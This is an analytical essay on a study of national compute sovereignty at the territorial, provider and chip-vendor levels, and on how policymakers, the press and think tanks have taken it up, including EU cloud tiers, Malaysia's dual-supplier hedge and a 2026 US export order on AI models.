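The United States leads at all three levels. It hosts more compute than any other country, its companies run most of the regions in the census, and its vendors supply the accelerators in nearly all of them. But most of those vendors' chips are made in Taiwan. If the accelerator level were based on the place of manufacture instead of the vendor's nationality, the United States would also depend on a foreign supplier.

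Depending on a foreign chip seller carries different risks from depending on a foreign factory. The seller's home government can easily forbid a sale, and for most of the world that government is the American one. A war, blockade or earthquake where the chips are made could stop production. A disruption in Taiwan would leave existing American data centres running, but they would soon struggle to expand or replace worn-out chips. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu observe that US and Chinese companies have begun to invest more in their own accelerators, partly because of such supply-chain worries. Designing chips in-house makes Google or Amazon less dependent on Nvidia, but does little to reduce their dependence on Taiwan if the same factories make the new chips.

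## How the study is used in policy debates

A government could choose different policies depending on which of the three levels it prioritises, and Hawkins and colleagues do not recommend one level over the others. A health ministry that fears foreign court orders, for instance, would care most about who owns the data centres. A research ministry that can't find enough chips for its universities might accept foreign owners if the chips are available.

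Domestic data centres make a whole country's supply of compute more secure, but many of their social and environmental harms fall on the districts where they are built. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a study of the Global South, focuses on compute because compute has a larger physical footprint than the other parts of AI sovereignty, which are data, models and norms.

Hawkins and colleagues add that regional and supply-chain approaches involve different trade-offs. African governments, for example, have discussed shared regional hubs, which would divide the cost but leave every member except the host reliant on computing facilities in a neighbour's territory and subject to its laws. Under a supply-chain approach, a country could try to become indispensable to chipmakers instead of hosting more chips. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty Through Managed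 Dependence* urges Australia to become a leading supplier of processed gallium, a semiconductor material, outside China. That might give Australia bargaining power, but it would not give Australian universities the compute to train models.

### Press and institutional uptake

The study reached most readers through a June 2025 New York Times story, which the NZ Herald reprinted. The story includes results from all three levels of the study's framework but does not explain the framework itself. It describes a global divide between countries that have AI compute and more than 150 that have none. One of its examples is Qhala, a Kenyan start-up that is building a language model for African languages and rents compute outside Africa. Qhala's staff cram their work into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster. Their experience suggests that sending training jobs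 abroad, though fairly easy in principle, is harder for a small firm with a slow connection.

In the same story, Lehdonvirta compared compute with oil, saying that oil-producing countries have had an outsized influence on world affairs and that "compute producers could have something similar" because they control access to a critical resource. The comparison reflects how concentrated the supply is, but it is less clear who the producer is. Citing the study, iAfrica reports that South Africa has four AI-enabled regions, two for training and two for inference, as many as South Korea or Australia. But foreign companies own all four and decide who may rent the chips.

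Many oil states were once in a similar position, because foreign companies ran their oil fields until governments nationalised them. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) looks to that history for lessons about AI. Nationalising compute would probably achieve less. An oil field can produce for decades, but the chips in a seized data centre would be outdated within a few years, and the government would have to buy replacements abroad.

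The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology, cites the paper in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, but the report's figures match the newspaper's, including the 32 host countries. The ITU uses the country count and the ownership share but not the results on chips, and argues that a few hubs capture most of the economic gains from AI. It also describes all 32 countries as hosting compute "essential for advanced AI development", although only 24 had training-relevant chips. Deloitte kept that distinction and also mentioned the reliance on foreign clouds and chips.

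Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) lists the same three meanings of "compute sovereignty", without the numbers, to show how vague the wider term "AI sovereignty" is. The article doesn't name Hawkins, Lehdonvirta or Wu, but the match is close enough that the Oxford paper is a likely source. The institute's later brief, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), links to the New York Times story instead of the paper.

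Some accounts of the study are wrong. The Malaysian gadget site TechNave told readers in *This study shows how Compute Sovereignty can shape a nation's AI* that Malaysia would need to invest in local chip design and production to move towards compute sovereignty. The study treats this as one of three possible aims, not as a requirement.

### Europe's proposed tiers

The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act was still a proposal in August 2026, when the policy researcher Haakon Huynh discussed it for Tech Policy Press. It would create four sovereignty tiers, with stricter rules on European ownership and location for more sensitive work. It would in effect exclude non-EU cloud companies from the most sensitive work and mainly require them to keep data in Europe for the rest.

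The tiers therefore cover the territorial and provider levels. In Huynh's account, they do not cover the nationality of the chip vendor, so a French cloud company that runs entirely on Nvidia hardware could presumably still qualify for sensitive work.

Under the ownership rule, customers with sensitive AI work would lose access to at least 21 of the 27 AI-enabled regions that the census counted in the EU, though they could also turn to local providers that it left out. Huynh expects higher costs and short-term gaps in capability, which seems right. Exoscale's chief executive, Mathias Nobauer, told the New York Times that many European businesses want to rely less on American companies but that the change will take time.

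Ownership rules also have to deal with services that have a local owner but run on foreign technology. Meinhardt and colleagues describe two in France. The defence and technology company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs on Google's cloud technology, and a group of French companies owns Bleu, which runs on Microsoft's. This structure is meant to put the data out of reach of American courts. They think Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud gives weaker legal protection because Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries.

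S3NS and Bleu would presumably count as French at the provider level, but they need American software, which none of the three levels covers.

### Malaysia's two suppliers

Malaysia has taken almost the opposite approach and hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres. Huynh describes this as a hedge, because Malaysia could turn to one supplier if the other's government threatened to cut it off. But data in Malaysia may be subject to both American and Chinese laws. When the United States and China pressed Malaysia to choose a side, its government reaffirmed its neutrality and defended the arrangement as part of its sovereignty strategy.

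Huynh uses two concepts from the political scientist Stephen Krasner to explain the contrast. A state has "Westphalian" sovereignty when outsiders don't interfere in its affairs, and "interdependence" sovereignty when it controls what crosses its borders. On this view, Malaysia gives up some Westphalian sovereignty to keep an exit option. The EU's proposal would shield sensitive work from foreign laws but leave Europe dependent on the same large companies for most other work.

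The study's strict test counts only domestic owners, so it doesn't capture Malaysia's strategy. A country with two rival foreign suppliers gets the same result as a country with one. A reader would have to check each provider's nationality to see the difference.

The hedge is weaker at the accelerator level. Chinese companies ran 19 AI-enabled regions outside China, and the NZ Herald reports that all but three used Nvidia chips. Alibaba's data centres in Malaysia may therefore depend on American chips just as Amazon's do. If so, Malaysia has some protection against a dispute with Amazon or the American courts, but much less against a change in US chip policy. Chinese chips could eventually strengthen the hedge.

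### National projects and American chips

Governments that build their own data centres face the same problem, and Nvidia has made a business of supplying them. Meinhardt and colleagues found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", data centres it sells as a complete package. Local telecoms companies often run them. Nvidia reportedly gets about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue, from sovereign AI.

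An AI factory of this kind can raise a country's standing at the territorial and provider levels, because it is a domestic company's data centre on domestic soil. It can also give local developers their first access to powerful chips. But the dependence on Nvidia becomes harder to end, because the buyer would have to rewrite much of its code to switch to another chipmaker. The more immediate risk is US export controls on Nvidia chips, which considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

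### Whether sovereignty is the right aim

In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) argue that almost no country can control everything it needs for AI. Their report, from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, covers the supply chain from minerals and energy through chips and data centres to models and skilled workers. A few countries or companies dominate some of these stages, so even a very expensive national programme would leave gaps. It might also produce data centres nobody wants to use, or serve as cover for protectionism.

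They propose "managed interdependence" instead. A government would list its dependencies at each stage, decide which ones it can realistically reduce, and spread the remaining risk across several suppliers and allies. It would also use technical standards and public contracts to make switching suppliers easier. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC are among Brookings' donors and could lose business if governments favoured domestic suppliers. The authors say donations did not influence their findings.

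Tanner and colleagues count the EU, with the United States and China, among the leaders across most of the supply chain, including digital infrastructure. However, the Oxford data show that non-European companies ran most of the EU's AI-enabled regions. A government that listed the data centres on its territory but not the companies running them could miss one of its largest dependencies.

The first argument for domestic control is that a supplier might refuse to sell. Kenya's president attended a state dinner in Washington in 2024, but months later the US left Kenya off a list of countries with open access to advanced chips. Hardy Pemhiwa, who runs the African technology company Cassava, told the New York Times that Africa can't afford to outsource its AI sovereignty. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, made a similar argument for a $4 billion investment plan. Stanford FSI's *AI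 Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that domestic capacity may deter a cut-off, presumably because a cut-off does less damage to a country that has a fallback. A country might also deter a supplier by controlling something the supplier needs, such as critical minerals.

One weakness of managed interdependence is that partnerships do not necessarily change who has the power. Stanford HAI favours a similar approach but warns that limited control over foreign technology can create a false sense of security while sellers keep their leverage. By contrast, the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that full self-sufficiency is too slow and expensive, and impossible for most countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that countries behind the frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from building it themselves.

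The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Cassava's plan for five African data centres would cost $500 million and meet only 10 to 20 percent of the region's demand, by the company's own estimate. It also relies on Nvidia chips, and Google is one of Cassava's investors. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues for a middle position, in which countries pool enough compute to make their dependence reversible and otherwise rely on rules and market power. The two sides disagree mostly about how much domestic capacity is worth paying for as insurance. The census identifies where a country is exposed, but it doesn't measure how likely a cut-off is or how much harm it would do.

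Hawkins has since moved away from a strict idea of sovereignty. In the Carnegie podcast *Scarcity, Sovereignty, Strategy* (Ranjan and Hawkins, 2025), Hawkins discussed why a yes-or-no view of it is misleading. The Tech Policy Design Institute, which Hawkins co-founded, now prefers the term "AI agency". The institute defines this as a country's ability to maintain access, control, choice and leverage across the AI ecosystem, according to ACS's *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2025). IT Brief Australia reports that a later assessment of Australia, with Hawkins as lead author, covered 103 capabilities and concluded that no country should try to dominate them all.

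A country can gain leverage by hosting foreign-owned data centres as well as by owning domestic ones. The United States Studies Centre proposes that Australia let American companies build data centres there if Australians get access to the leading models in return. In an interview with Walker (2026), *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia*, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that training compute would give Australia more leverage than inference compute. This is plausible if developers are short of large sites and can't quickly replace one, but less so if they have spare capacity elsewhere and could move the work.

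### Dependence on foreign models

Access to models became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect on 12 June and the department ended it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

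The Commerce Department sent a single company, Anthropic, a letter requiring a licence for any export of the models. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented.

None of the study's three levels measures this kind of dependence. Even in a country with its own data centres, cloud companies and chips, citizens would have lost access to both models. The order also had a faster effect than a chip ban, which leaves existing chips running. It covered citizens of allied countries too, which complicates any strategy that relies on alliances to secure access.

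Domestic compute would have helped only a country that also had another model to run on it. Meinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend open-weight models, which users can download and run without the developer's permission. They add that large-scale use usually still requires proprietary chips and cloud services, so a government that wants this fallback also has to secure the hardware before a dispute begins.
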